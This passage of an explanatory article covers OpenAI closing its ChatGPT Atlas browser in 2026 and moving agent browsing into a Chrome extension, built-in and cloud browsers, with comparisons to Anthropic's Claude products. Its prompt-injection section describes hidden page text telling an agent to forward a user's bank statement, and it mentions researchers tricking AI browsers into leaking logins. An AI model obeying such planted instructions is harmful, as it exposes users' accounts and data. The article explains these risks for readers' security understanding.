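# OpenAI's move from the ChatGPT Atlas browser to an extension for Chrome

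## What OpenAI and Anthropic changed in 2026

ChatGPT Atlas was OpenAI's web browser. It let ChatGPT read the page on the screen, click buttons and fill in forms when the user asked. OpenAI closed Atlas after less than ten months and now offers the same kind of help elsewhere, including in an extension for Google's Chrome browser.

OpenAI launched the Atlas browser on 21 October 2025, at first only for Macs (*Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, 2025). On 9 July 2026 the company announced in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) that it would retire Atlas, which stopped working on 9 August. On 26 August Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, put a browser inside the desktop app for Claude Cowork, its product for handing tasks to its AI model Claude. On 15 October OpenAI expanded its Chrome extension so that ChatGPT could read a user's open tabs and, on request, operate them.

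In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it was closing Atlas. Its closure notice, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, named two successors, a new ChatGPT desktop app with a built-in browser and the existing Chrome extension, which was updated. The notice pointed users to the app for more demanding tasks and to the extension for help while browsing in Chrome, so the extension was arguably the less important successor at that point. Some accounts that summer misleadingly said that OpenAI had given up on browsers or swapped its own for a Chrome add-on. Engadget objected the day after the announcement, when headlines were already calling the browser dead, and argued in *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (2026) that OpenAI had split Atlas in two.

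The closure notice leaves out a third product, a browser that ChatGPT can use on a remote computer. On 25 August, OpenAI extended it to some websites that require the user to sign in. The functions of Atlas are therefore now divided among three products, only one of which depends on Chrome. OpenAI told people leaving Atlas that they could export their bookmarks to Chrome and their cookies and passwords to the ChatGPT desktop app, though the closure notice offers cookie export only "where available".

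In 2026, Anthropic gave Claude its own browser in Cowork but kept its Chrome extension, Claude in Chrome. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*, the extension "keeps working and stays your default" for people who already use it. Only those without it get the new browser automatically, and TNW's *Claude now has its own browser* (2026) mentions that users can switch back to the extension in the settings. TNW's headline also said that Claude "no longer needs the Chrome extension", which helps explain why the browser has been described as a replacement. The headline was right in a narrow sense, because Cowork could previously use websites only through the extension.

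Anthropic was expanding its Chrome extension at the time, which suggests that it was not preparing to drop the product. About two weeks before the new browser appeared, the company announced in *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* that conversations in the extension would join the user's Cowork history, so a task started in a Chrome tab could be finished in the desktop or phone app. It has also opened the extension to every paid plan (*Claude in Chrome is generally available*). OpenAI and Anthropic now each have an extension for Chrome and a browser inside their desktop app. Voorhees (2026), in *Anthropic Introduces an In-App Browser for Claude Cowork*, saw Anthropic "moving in the same direction as OpenAI".

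### What an AI agent does in a browser

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in steps by using tools. In a browser, those tools are reading a page, clicking, typing and opening tabs. The model receives the page as text or a screenshot and outputs an action, such as clicking a button. The browser performs the action, and the model receives the updated page. This repeats until the task is finished or the agent has to ask the user something.

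*ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) reproduces one of the sample requests that OpenAI published in October. In it, the user tells ChatGPT to fill out a registration form with the details in an event brief, "and stop before submitting". To do this, an agent has to read the brief, find the form, match each detail to a field, type it in, and leave the form unsubmitted. A chatbot without tools could write out the same details, but the user would have to copy them into the form by hand.

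ChatGPT has two modes that roughly separate reading from acting. Chat answers questions, and Work carries out tasks. In the Chrome extension, as Rijo explains, Chat can gather information from open tabs, while Work can also control them. *ChatGPT can now do more in Google Chrome* (Gangwar, 2026) describes OpenAI's example of comparing sofas across several shopping tabs, which requires only reading. Sending the shop a message requires acting, and a mistake there is harder to undo. Anthropic's nearest counterpart to Work is Claude Cowork.

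### Cookies and signed-in sessions

Much of what people want such an agent to work with requires a login, such as email, invoices or a customer database at work. So the way a website identifies its visitors matters a good deal.

By default, a website doesn't connect one page request with the next, so it uses a cookie to recognise a returning browser. A cookie is a small file that the site gives the browser, which sends it back with each later request. When someone signs in with a password, the site typically issues a cookie that represents the successful login, so it doesn't have to ask for the password on every page. This state, in which a website treats the browser as a particular user, is called a signed-in session. It lasts until it expires or the user ends it, for example by deleting the cookie. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* warns that clearing a site's data signs the user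 out.

Each browser keeps its own cookies, so a person who is signed in to an email account in Chrome still has to sign in separately in Firefox, even on the same computer. A cookie works for anyone who has a copy of it, so OpenAI asked people leaving Atlas not to share exported cookie or session files unless they trusted the recipient and understood what access the files might give.

An agent doesn't need a password if it works in a browser where the user has already signed in. It can open the inbox and send a message, which the email service will usually treat as the account holder's own. An agent in a fresh browser with no cookies sees only what the public can see until somebody signs in.

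### Four places for the agent's browser

The products differ in how they give the agent a browser. The four possible setups vary in who makes the browser, whose signed-in sessions the agent uses, and where the browser runs.

| Place | Whose software is it? | Whose signed-in sessions? | Where does it run? | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standalone browser | The AI company's | The user's, in that browser | On the user's computer | ChatGPT Atlas (closed) |
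| Extension | The add-on is the AI company's, the browser another company's | The user's, in their everyday browser | On the user's computer | ChatGPT extension, Claude in Chrome |
| Built-in browser | The AI company's | Separate ones, which the user sets up or copies over | On the user's computer, inside a desktop app | Browsers in the ChatGPT and Claude desktop apps |
| Cloud browser | The AI company's | Separate ones, which the user sets up remotely | On the AI company's servers | ChatGPT's cloud browser |

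Atlas was a standalone browser, a separate program that users installed, like Chrome or Safari. OpenAI intended it to replace the user's old browser, so when a user first opened Atlas, it offered to import their bookmarks, saved passwords and browsing history. Its agent could work on sites where the user was signed in, or in a logged-out mode without access to those accounts.

Atlas was only partly OpenAI's own software. It ran on Chromium, as The Decoder noted in *OpenAI launches Atlas, a new web browser built around ChatGPT integration*. Chromium is open-source browser code, which anyone may use and change. Google leads its development and builds Chrome from it, and Microsoft uses it for Edge. OpenAI therefore started from largely the same code as Google, but designed what it added. OpenAI also had to maintain Atlas, and the steady supply of security fixes a browser needs was one of the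 reasons it gave users for leaving Atlas before the closing date.

With an extension, OpenAI writes the add-on, but Google makes the browser and decides what add-ons may do in it. Chrome asks the user to accept a list of permissions during installation. *Codex Chrome extension*, an OpenAI guide named after the company's coding agent, lists reading and changing the user's data on all websites among them. The agent can then work in the browser the user already uses every day, with its open tabs and signed-in sessions. The guide gives Gmail, LinkedIn and the sales software Salesforce as typical sites.

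On 31 August OpenAI made its extension available for Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi, which, like Chrome, are built on Chromium. That month, Anthropic wrote that Claude in Chrome did not yet run on other Chromium browsers.

A built-in browser opens inside the AI company's desktop app, next to the conversation, and is separate from the user's everyday browser. ChatGPT's built-in browser "uses its own browser state", according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, so it has none of the cookies, tabs or add-ons in the user's Chrome. OpenAI recommends it for public pages and for tasks the user wants to keep inside the app, and recommends the Chrome extension for tasks that need an existing signed-in session. In the desktop app, users can choose between them by typing @ and picking "Browser" or "Chrome", as OpenAI explains in *Using your computer and browser*.

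Users can sign in to websites inside either company's built-in browser, although it is separate from their own. Anthropic also lets them copy logins from another browser, one site at a time. TNW missed this option when it reported that Claude's browser has no access to accounts unless the user enters the logins by hand. Anthropic cautions in its help page *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* that logins in this browser stay available to Claude in later Cowork sessions on the same computer.

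A cloud browser is also separate, but it runs on the AI company's servers, where the agent operates it. It keeps its own cookies, and OpenAI has the user sign in through a form that passes the password to the remote browser without showing it to the model. A task can continue after the user closes their laptop. However, some websites block automated visitors, so a page that opens normally on the user's own machine may not open in a cloud browser.

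The built-in and cloud versions are easy to confuse because a user can give instructions to both from a phone. The browser can run in a different place from the AI model. For example, Anthropic says a Cowork session runs in the cloud, but the built-in browser runs on the user's computer, and Claude can use it only while the desktop app is open and online. Voorhees points out that Claude loses access to the browser if the user switches the computer off.

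### Prompt injection

Any agent that reads web pages can encounter prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a page or message to divert the agent from what its user asked. Anthropic says attackers hide these instructions in places such as web pages, emails and documents, and that the user may not be able to see them.

The attack is possible because a language model receives both the user's request and the page's content as text, and has no fully reliable way to separate them. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare three hotels, and one hotel's page contains an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to open the user's email and forward the latest bank statement to a certain address. A person would not notice the instruction, but an agent reads it along with the room prices and may follow it.

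The extent of that damage depends largely on which signed-in sessions the agent can reach. When OpenAI launched Atlas, it warned that hidden instructions could lead to the theft of data from sites where the user was logged in, or to actions the user never intended. It suggested the logged-out mode as one way to limit the exposure. In the hotel example, an agent working through an extension could find the email account open, while an agent in a new built-in browser would get only as far as the login page.

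A separate browser can keep an agent misled by prompt injection away from the user's accounts, but only accounts that the user has not signed in to there or copied over. It does not make the agent better at recognising the attack. Anthropic states that its built-in browser carries the same prompt injection risks as any other agent that acts in a browser, and that it uses the same safeguards as the extension, which reduce the risk without eliminating it.

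## Atlas as a separate browser, and why OpenAI closed it

Atlas looked much like Chrome, with ChatGPT built in around the web page. A new tab opened with a box for a web address or a question. On any website, an "Ask ChatGPT" button opened a sidebar where ChatGPT could summarise the page, answer questions about it or start a task. Users could also highlight a passage in an email or form and have ChatGPT rewrite it in place. Atlas ran on Chromium, so it accepted add-ons from the Chrome Web Store, as Platformer's early review, *Five ways of thinking about OpenAI's new browser*, noted.

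An optional feature, browser memories, let ChatGPT remember details from the pages a user visited and bring them up later. OpenAI gave the example of a job seeker who asks for all the postings they looked at last week and a summary of industry trends. Users could view and archive these memories, and deleting their browsing history also deleted the related memories. They could also stop ChatGPT from seeing particular sites. OpenAI did not train its models on the pages people browsed unless they opted in. However, if they had already allowed training on their ChatGPT conversations, that permission also covered conversations in Atlas, including any web content they attached.

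The browser was free, but agent mode, in which ChatGPT opened tabs and clicked on pages by itself, required a Plus, Pro or Business subscription. Plus cost $20 a month, and a column in the Taipei Times (2025) predicted that the price would put people off. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user planning a dinner party gives the agent a recipe, and it finds a grocery shop, fills the cart and places the order. At launch the agent could not download files, run code, install add-ons or use the browser's saved passwords, and on banking sites it paused to make sure the user was watching. Platformer's reviewer found that it worked "with excruciating slowness".

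### Development on the Mac

OpenAI released Atlas for macOS and wrote that versions for Windows, iOS and Android were "coming soon", but none of them shipped. After the closure announcement, BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2026) relayed one user's complaint that OpenAI had not even put out a public beta. Only Mac owners could use Atlas, and some of them worked mainly on another computer. In *Cloud Compute Atlas*, the blogger thezvi described trying to write a post in the browser and mostly giving up, partly because it meant switching from a Windows machine to a Mac. He also judged Atlas "clearly not ready to use as a main browser".

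The release notes, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* (2026), run to 10 March 2026 and list 17 updates in the 20 weeks after launch. Much of the work went into features people expect of any browser. Two days after launch, OpenAI fixed typing in Korean and Japanese, and within a week it repaired the add-on for the password manager 1Password. In November it let users import add-ons from their old browser and choose Google as their default search engine. It added separate profiles for work and home in December and tab groups in January, both of which Chrome already had. Another January update introduced an automatic mode that chose between ChatGPT and Google for each search.

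The notes also record work on the AI features. In February, ChatGPT gained the ability to sort a user's tabs into groups using browser memories. OpenAI also made the agent more persistent at tedious jobs, such as searching hundreds of emails for things to do, and tried to stop people from accidentally sending it ordinary chat messages. Of the three items on OpenAI's roadmap at launch, the notes include multiple profiles and better tools for web developers, but not ways for developers of ChatGPT apps to get their apps noticed in Atlas.

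These notes give an idea of how much work it takes to make a browser, even one based on Chromium. OpenAI was putting a good part of its effort into catching up with Chrome on one operating system, and had yet to release the other three versions. The notes don't show when work on Atlas ended, since a browser can receive security fixes without a published note.

### The argument for owning a browser

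OpenAI began its case for Atlas by arguing that people already do much of their work in the browser. "Your browser is where all of your work, tools, and context come together", the company wrote in its launch post. Chief executive Sam Altman said in the launch broadcast that the browser "is already where a ton of work and life happens", according to Fortune's *OpenAI unveils its Atlas web browser in a bid to supplant Google* (2025).

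From this OpenAI inferred that an AI assistant belongs in the browser, where it can see what the user sees, remember what they looked at before, and act on the page. The launch post quotes a student who used to switch between her lecture slides and ChatGPT, taking a screenshot whenever she had a question. She no longer needed to because ChatGPT could see the slides. The inference seems sound for anyone who does most of their work on the web.

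OpenAI then concluded that it should make its own browser. Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025) reported that Altman called AI a "rare once-a-decade opportunity" to rethink what a browser can be. But even if an assistant belongs where people work, OpenAI didn't need its own browser, because the assistant can run in another company's browser if that browser allows it. A sidebar in Chrome would have served the student with the slides just as well. When Atlas came out, Anthropic was already offering an agent that worked inside Chrome, and Google had put its own assistant there.

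The argument also depends on OpenAI getting something from owning the browser that it could not get by working inside Chrome. Commentators at the time suggested several possible benefits.

Control over how a product reaches its users is probably the best of them. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's Atlas is more about ChatGPT than the web*, a republished TechCrunch article, pointed out that a week earlier Meta had closed WhatsApp, with its more than three billion monthly users, to outside chatbots, including ChatGPT. OpenAI could do nothing about it. Platformer made a similar argument about Google. Many of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were using it through Chrome, and Google would probably build more of ChatGPT's features into Chrome. Atlas was a way to win those people over first. The comparison with WhatsApp is imperfect, though, because anyone can open ChatGPT's website in Chrome without an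 extension, while a chatbot inside WhatsApp needs Meta's permission.

A company that owns the browser can also integrate its agent more deeply. Forrester's *Don't Call It A Browser War* argued that if OpenAI's browser handled sign-ins, shopping by AI agents could soon become practical. The TechCrunch article predicted that OpenAI would gain more control over the browser its agent used, which until then had run without a visible window. At launch, however, OpenAI made little use of the sign-in advantage because it barred the agent from using saved passwords or autofill. This was a sensible precaution, but it left the agent relying mainly on sessions where the user had already signed in, which an agent in an extension can also use.

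Forrester noted that OpenAI could also use Atlas to follow what its users did outside ChatGPT. Platformer compared this with Google's experience in search, where more searches produced better results, which attracted more searches and gave Google more places to show advertising. OpenAI chose not to train on browsed pages by default, which limited this benefit, at least for training.

These advantages all depend on how many people use the browser. A company that owns a browser with few users still has to reach everyone else through Chrome, and it learns little about what they do. So OpenAI also had to assume that many people would switch to Atlas.

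### Reasons to leave Chrome

Reviewers doubted that assumption from the first days. Platformer's reviewer wrote that Atlas was so familiar that it was hard to see why anyone would leave Chrome for it. The familiarity made switching easy but gave people less reason to do it. People who liked ChatGPT could already use it on the web, on their phones, in a desktop app and through other companies' add-ons. The Taipei Times column gave the new features little chance of persuading a meaningful number of Chrome users to switch.

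Platformer supported the objection by citing The Browser Company, a startup whose browser, Arc, rearranged the usual tabs and menus. The company spent years looking for features that would get people to leave Chrome, and promoted Arc with many blog posts and videos, but Arc barely passed one million App Store downloads. The software firm Atlassian later bought the company for $610 million, though Arc never threatened Chrome.

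Arc's history may be an imperfect guide to Atlas, because The Browser Company had to find its users one by one, whereas OpenAI could advertise to hundreds of millions of people who already used ChatGPT. Atlas also had a simpler pitch. Platformer granted that someone who used ChatGPT more often than Google might well prefer it. However, these people already had ChatGPT open in a Chrome tab, and Atlas saved them some copying and pasting but required them to switch browsers. The agent was the one feature that a ChatGPT tab could not easily match, but it was slow and available only to subscribers.

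Platformer's reviewer also questioned whether many people wanted an assistant in their browser, and suspected that AI companies overestimated how much time people spend booking holidays and ordering groceries. That doubt would apply equally to an extension. OpenAI later acknowledged a different problem, the difficulty of getting people to switch browsers, which applies only to a separate browser.

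### What OpenAI said about the closure

OpenAI announced the closure on 9 July 2026 as a small item among larger news. The main announcement, OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that gathers information from a user's apps and files and can spend hours turning it into spreadsheets, slides or documents. Thurrott's *OpenAI is Killing the Atlas Web Browser* described the end of Atlas as "buried" in the other news.

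James Sun of OpenAI announced that the company was closing Atlas in the last of a series of posts on X about the new browser features. In the post, which MacTrast's *OpenAI Shutting Down Its ChatGPT Atlas Browser* reproduces, Sun thanked the Atlas users who "took a leap of faith on a new browser" and wrote that OpenAI had built the new features on what it learned from them. That doesn't explain why OpenAI closed Atlas, because the company could have added a browser to its desktop app and kept Atlas as well.

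Sun gave more detail when pressed. In BGR's paraphrase, the team had found it much harder to get people to switch browsers than to build the features they needed into the browser they already used. Sun added that developing a whole browser did not draw on OpenAI's strengths in models and agents or fit the company's mission of making AI useful to everyone.

OpenAI had reason to present an unpopular decision favorably, and BGR only paraphrases Sun's reasons. Still, the remark about switching deserves more weight than the usual corporate explanation because it is a concession. Nine months after OpenAI asked the public to adopt a new browser, one of its own people was saying that getting them to switch was the hard part. The point about strengths also fits the release notes, which list many repairs to tabs, menus and bookmark bars. The appeal to the mission is weaker. A browser for Mac owners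 does not reach everyone, but OpenAI could have addressed that by releasing the Windows and phone versions it had promised.

The help page for users leaving Atlas gives no other reason for the closure. It mentions security maintenance only when advising them to stop using the browser, which OpenAI had already decided to discontinue.

### The plan for a single app

Press reports from March 2026, four months earlier, suggest a broader motive. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was developing a desktop "superapp" combining ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and Atlas. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI 'Superapp' to Merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas Browser*, which summarises the report, OpenAI wanted to simplify its range after launching several products, some of which had not caught on. An OpenAI spokeswoman said a single app would let teams work together more closely and help the research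 division concentrate on one central product.

The same report described a staff meeting at which Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief of applications, said the company could not let "side quests" distract it while Anthropic was winning over businesses and programmers. When OpenAI closed Atlas in July, several publications cited this remark and treated the browser as one of the side quests. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) grouped Atlas with the video app Sora, which OpenAI had shut down, and an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which it had shelved.

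The plan's existence is well supported. The spokeswoman discussed it on the record in March, and the app OpenAI released in July closely matched the description. There is less support for calling Atlas a side quest. Simo does not name Atlas in MacRumors' summary, and the plan described there gave the browser a place in the company's main product, which Sora did not get. Engadget rejected the label for much the same reason and agreed with a TechCrunch writer who had concluded that "the browser is a feature, not the destination".

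OpenAI chose to build on Codex, planning to give it more abilities first and then merge ChatGPT and Atlas into the app. By July more than five million people were using Codex every week, and PPC Land's *OpenAI kills Atlas browser, folds it into new ChatGPT Work agent* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure of over one million who used it for something other than software development. OpenAI published no comparable figure for Atlas. The Codex figures gave it evidence that people would hand ordinary office work to an agent in a desktop app.

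### How many people used Atlas

Many commentators assumed that Atlas closed because hardly anyone used it. Torres (2026), in *OpenAI Kills ChatGPT Atlas Browser After Less Than a Year*, wrote that it had not attracted a large user base, but gave no number. OpenAI does not appear to have published a count of Atlas users, and there seems to be no published estimate of Atlas's share of the browser market. Because OpenAI readily announces user numbers for ChatGPT and Codex, the lack of one for Atlas may suggest that it had few users, but this is weak evidence.

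The closest thing to a measurement is *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026), a monthly report from HUMAN Security, a company that helps websites detect bots. The report gives each product's share of the visits AI agents make to the sites of HUMAN Security's customers. Comet, a standalone browser from the AI search company Perplexity, had the largest share.

| Month in 2026 | Comet | Claude's Chrome extension | Atlas |
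| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May | 47% | 18.6% | 20.3% |
| June | 47.6% | 20.8% | 16.5% |
| July | 47.1% | 24% | 15.5% |
| August (Atlas closed on the 9th) | 40.7% | 22% | 4.1% |

Atlas's traffic was falling before OpenAI announced that it would close the browser. HUMAN Security reported a 9.2% drop in May, and the June figures imply a further drop of about 7%, even though agent traffic as a whole grew by 14.8% that month. Claude's extension also overtook Atlas in June.

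Comet was also a separate browser, and it accounted for nearly half of the traffic, so people will evidently use a new browser for this purpose. This arguably counts against PPC Land's suggestion that trailing Comet might have persuaded OpenAI to give up on a separate browser, though that remains possible. BGR observed that Atlas ran on fewer systems than Comet, which may have hurt it as much as being a separate browser did. The rise of Claude's extension fits Sun's explanation better, since the extension worked in a browser that people already had.

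HUMAN Security counts agent activity, so its figures don't show how many people used Atlas. They leave out anyone who browsed in Atlas without starting the agent, and they could count one frequent user of the agent many times. They also cover only the sites that the company protects. A fifth of the traffic in May is rather high for a product that ran only on Macs and whose agent only subscribers could use.

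ChatGPT Agent, which HUMAN Security counts separately from Atlas, rose from about 6% of the traffic in July to 19.8% in August, and the company thinks it may have absorbed the traffic Atlas lost. Codex appeared in the ranking for the first time, with 7.3%. OpenAI's products together reached about 31%, up from roughly 22% for Atlas and ChatGPT Agent in July. This is only one month of data, but OpenAI does not seem to have lost its agent users by closing the browser.

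In its coverage of the closure, The Next Web mentioned that researchers had recently tricked six AI browsers, including Atlas, into leaking users' login details, but it did not say that this was why Atlas closed. OpenAI has not given security flaws as a reason. They would be an odd reason, because the company moved the agent into other browsers, where it can still reach accounts the user has signed in to.

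### What users had to do

Atlas users had about 30 days to leave. OpenAI told them to export their bookmarks and import them into another browser, and gave step-by-step instructions for Chrome. Anyone who wanted to keep their open tabs had to bookmark them or copy the addresses into a document. Browsing history would not transfer either, so OpenAI advised people to save any pages they might need from it. ChatGPT conversations were safe because OpenAI stored them separately from the browser's data. The help page does not mention browser memories, which had been one of the main reasons to use Atlas.

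OpenAI's instructions on cookies were inconsistent. OpenAI promised "export options where available" in one passage, but said in a troubleshooting entry that cookies and active sessions "cannot be imported into another browser". Elsewhere it said that Chrome might not import cookies without "a supported import path", which implies that one could exist. People moving to Chrome had to expect to sign in to each website again.

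OpenAI asked company administrators to find out which employees used Atlas, check that the desktop app or the Chrome extension was available to those employees, and rewrite any internal instructions that mentioned Atlas. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Atlas Shuts Down Aug. 9* (2026) advised companies to test their essential workflows in the replacement before uninstalling Atlas.

Switching to Atlas was easier than leaving it. Atlas offered to import browser data during setup, and from January it could also copy cookies from Chrome. For users who wanted to leave, the help page had instructions only for moving bookmarks.

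## How the ChatGPT extension reads and controls tabs

OpenAI's Chrome extension predates the announcement that Atlas would close. It began in May 2026 as a tool for Codex, the company's coding agent, and OpenAI turned it into a general ChatGPT extension over the next five months.

### From Codex to ChatGPT

OpenAI released the Codex extension on 7 May for Macs and PCs. The Codex desktop app already had a function called Computer Use, which lets the agent operate other programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Now Works in Chrome With New Extension* reports that OpenAI added the extension because most of the common tasks people gave Computer Use took place in a browser. An extension could do those tasks faster and work on websites that had no ready-made connection to Codex.

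Programmers could use Codex to test web apps in Chrome, but OpenAI also meant the extension for office work. Its Chrome Web Store page, OpenAI's *Codex*, mentioned updating records, reviewing dashboards and filling in forms on sites where the user is signed in. At one point, while the extension was still called Codex, the page showed 11 users. On 19 October it showed seven million, according to Digital Matters' *The ChatGPT Chrome Extension Now Acts on Your Tabs* (2026), a guide for IT departments.

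Both figures are for the same extension, which OpenAI has since renamed ChatGPT. Every Chrome extension has a permanent identifier, and OpenAI's May guide to the Codex extension and Gangwar's October article about the ChatGPT extension link to the same one. The seven million figure covers everyone who has the extension, including people who only ask it questions, so it doesn't show how many let ChatGPT operate their tabs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search* is a different extension, which only makes ChatGPT the default search engine in Chrome.

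When OpenAI announced the end of Atlas on 9 July, its release notes mentioned a ChatGPT "sidebar, where available" for people browsing in Chrome. On 30 July, the company announced that people could use Side Chat, a panel for talking to ChatGPT next to a web page, to ask about a YouTube video, several open tabs or highlighted text. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just got a major upgrade* noted that users could now try such features without leaving Chrome.

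When OpenAI brought the extension to Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi on 31 August, it left Side Chat out of the Opera version. Opera users can still refer ChatGPT to an open tab, or start a browser task from the desktop app.

### What was new in October

OpenAI announced the upgrade of 15 October in a thread on X, where it promised to bring "the power of computer use to anyone who uses Chrome". The upgrade isn't in the company's release notes, whose entries for that day cover new voices, a plan for academic laboratories and a change to ChatGPT's website builder.

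Side Chat users had been able to ask about their open tabs since July, and Codex had been able to control the browser since May. In its August release note, OpenAI invited people to "ask ChatGPT to complete a browser task from the desktop app". The thread and the headlines that followed, such as Slashdot's *ChatGPT Can Peek At Your Chrome Tabs Now* (2026), made the upgrade sound newer than it was.

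The sidebar now contains the user's whole ChatGPT history and offers both Chat and Work. Users can start a task there while looking at the page it concerns. Under the earlier instructions, they started it in the desktop app. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT gets deeper Google Chrome integration including control over tabs*, compared the sidebar to the Gemini one that Google builds into Chrome.

OpenAI also began to describe ChatGPT as acting in the tabs a user already has open. The Codex extension worked in its own tab groups, one for each task, to keep the agent's pages separate from the user's. In August, OpenAI still described open tabs as something to use "as context". In October, one of its sample requests was to fill out "the form I have open". Another function was to sort the user's own tabs into groups, which Atlas had been able to do since February. Some of this may already have worked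 in the summer without OpenAI advertising it.

*What ChatGPT reading your Chrome tabs means for you* (Owen, 2026), citing The Verge, reports that users with the extension installed can now also let ChatGPT view their open tabs by tagging Chrome in ChatGPT's website or desktop app. Owen advises users to assume that the tabs enter the chat when they tag Chrome, and to close sensitive ones first.

The upgrade mostly combined functions that OpenAI had released separately and made them available to more people. It is still a significant change for anyone who had installed the extension only to ask questions about web pages.

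### The permissions Chrome grants

OpenAI lists eight permissions that Chrome may ask the user to accept during installation, but it doesn't give a reason for each. Each permission allows the same things for any extension.

| Permission, as Chrome words it | What an extension can do with it |
| --- | --- |
| Access the page debugger | Inspect a page, take screenshots of it, and send it clicks and key presses |
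| Read and change all your data on all websites | Read the text of any page the user can open, including pages behind a login, and alter it |
| Read and change your browsing history on all your signed-in devices | Look up or delete visited pages, including those from a phone that shares its history with Chrome |
| Manage your downloads | Start, stop and find downloads |
| View and manage your tab groups | Create groups, name them and rearrange them |
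| Communicate with cooperating native applications | Exchange messages with a program on the computer, here the desktop app |
| Read and change your bookmarks | Find, add or delete bookmarks |
| Display notifications | Alert the user, for example when a task needs attention |

The debugger permission is probably the most important for controlling tabs. Web developers use Chrome's debugger to find faults in a page and control it in detail. A program connected to the debugger can press a button at a given position on the page or type into a field, and the website will usually respond as it would to a person. The permission to read and change website data partly overlaps with this one, because it lets the extension run its own small programs inside a page, for instance to collect the text.

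The permission to communicate with native applications lets the extension connect to the rest of ChatGPT. *Codex for Chrome* (2026), a blog guide from May, describes how the extension and the desktop app exchange messages through a channel that Chrome provides. When someone starts a task in the app, the AI model, which runs on OpenAI's servers, chooses an action such as clicking "Next". The app passes the instruction to the extension, which carries it out in the tab and returns the result. If this connection breaks, ChatGPT can't use Chrome, and OpenAI's troubleshooting advice is largely about restoring the connection.

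Digital Matters lists much the same permissions for the October version as OpenAI listed in May for the Codex extension, so the upgrade seems to have relied on access that users had already granted. Chrome prompts users again only when an update needs another sensitive permission, so a company that gets broad access at the start can add functions later without a new prompt.

Anthropic's extension works in much the same way. Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude in Chrome* explains each permission by its technical name. "sidePanel" lets Claude appear beside the page, "storage" saves the user's preferences, and "scripting" lets Claude read the text of web pages. The first two don't appear in OpenAI's list because Chrome treats them as harmless and shows no warning for them. Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome Safely* says that Claude's permissions let it read, click, type, navigate and fill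 in forms from the side panel. Both extensions depend on the same Chrome features, and any other company's agent extension would need most of them too.

### OpenAI's own approvals

Once the user accepts Chrome's permissions, Chrome lets the extension read and change nearly any page, so OpenAI adds narrower limits of its own.

By default, ChatGPT asks before it uses a website for the first time. The user can allow the site for the current chat, always allow it, or refuse. ChatGPT saves permanent answers in an allowlist and a blocklist, which the user can edit in the settings. It can use sites on the allowlist without asking again and should not use those on the blocklist. If the user removes a site from either list, ChatGPT may ask about it the next time.

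These approvals apply to a whole site, such as example.com, rather than a single page or action. If someone permanently allows their webmail site so that ChatGPT can find one receipt, ChatGPT can also open the mailbox in later tasks. OpenAI also has separate confirmations for sensitive actions. Its release notes for 31 August mention them in an entry about tools that work only in the app's built-in browser, but don't list the actions. OpenAI's examples for the cloud browser are completing a reservation or a payment, and similar actions probably need confirmation in the extension too.

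Users can also turn off the website prompts. OpenAI labels both this setting and the agent's access to browsing history "Elevated Risk". History can contain search terms, the addresses of a company's internal pages and activity from other devices, and OpenAI warns that a malicious page could make the agent more likely to copy this information elsewhere. ChatGPT must ask each time before consulting the history, and users cannot grant permanent access.

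OpenAI's software enforces the site approvals. If it failed to ask about a site, Chrome would not block access, because the user has already agreed to the extension's permissions. The approvals are still useful because they make the user decide about each site at the time of the task, but they depend on OpenAI's software working as intended and on the user reading the prompts. People tend to click through prompts when they see many similar ones.

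Chrome profiles offer a firmer boundary. Each profile has its own cookies, bookmarks and extensions, and according to OpenAI's guide, the extension must be installed in the profile where the user wants ChatGPT to work. A cautious user could create a separate profile for ChatGPT and sign in there only to the accounts it needs. This loses some of the convenience, though, because the main reason to choose an extension is that the user is already signed in to their accounts.

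Anthropic also combines several layers of control. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a menu next to the message box where users choose among three permission modes. In ordinary chats in the Claude desktop app, users have to turn on the connection to Chrome for each conversation.

### Reading a tab and acting in it

Schoon's article reproduces seven sample requests from OpenAI that give a fair idea of the difference between Chat and Work. Three require only reading: comparing couches, comparing pricing pages with a list of requirements, and explaining an article in plain English. Three others require ChatGPT to change something on a website, by entering vendors in a comparison sheet, completing an event registration, or filling in a dentist's form and adding the appointment to two calendars.

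The seventh is harder to classify. It asks ChatGPT to compare contractors across the open tabs and then draft an email to the most suitable one. ChatGPT could write the draft in the chat, which involves only reading and writing. It could also open the user's mailbox and create the draft there, which counts as acting because ChatGPT is working inside their email account, though the user may not care about the difference.

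When ChatGPT reads a tab, the extension passes the page's content to the model without changing the page. Any resulting mistakes are ordinary chatbot mistakes, such as a wrong price in a table, and the user can check them against the page.

Reading tabs still poses a privacy risk. Digital Matters notes that whatever ChatGPT reads leaves the browser and becomes part of the conversation. This hardly matters for a public shop page, but for a tab with medical results or a customer list it may matter more than a badly completed form. Even an employee who would never let an agent send messages might break their employer's rules by asking it to summarise a tab containing confidential information.

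According to OpenAI's thread, Work mode controls the tabs. Rijo noticed that Schoon's report differs on this point, but the thread is the better source for it. Codex can also still start browser tasks, according to Digital Matters.

### Filling in a registration form

The best example of the whole process is a request Rijo reproduces to fill in a registration form from an event brief without submitting it. Suppose the brief is an online document in one tab and the organiser's form is in another. OpenAI has not published a step-by-step account of this task, but most of the steps are fairly clear from its documentation of the extension.

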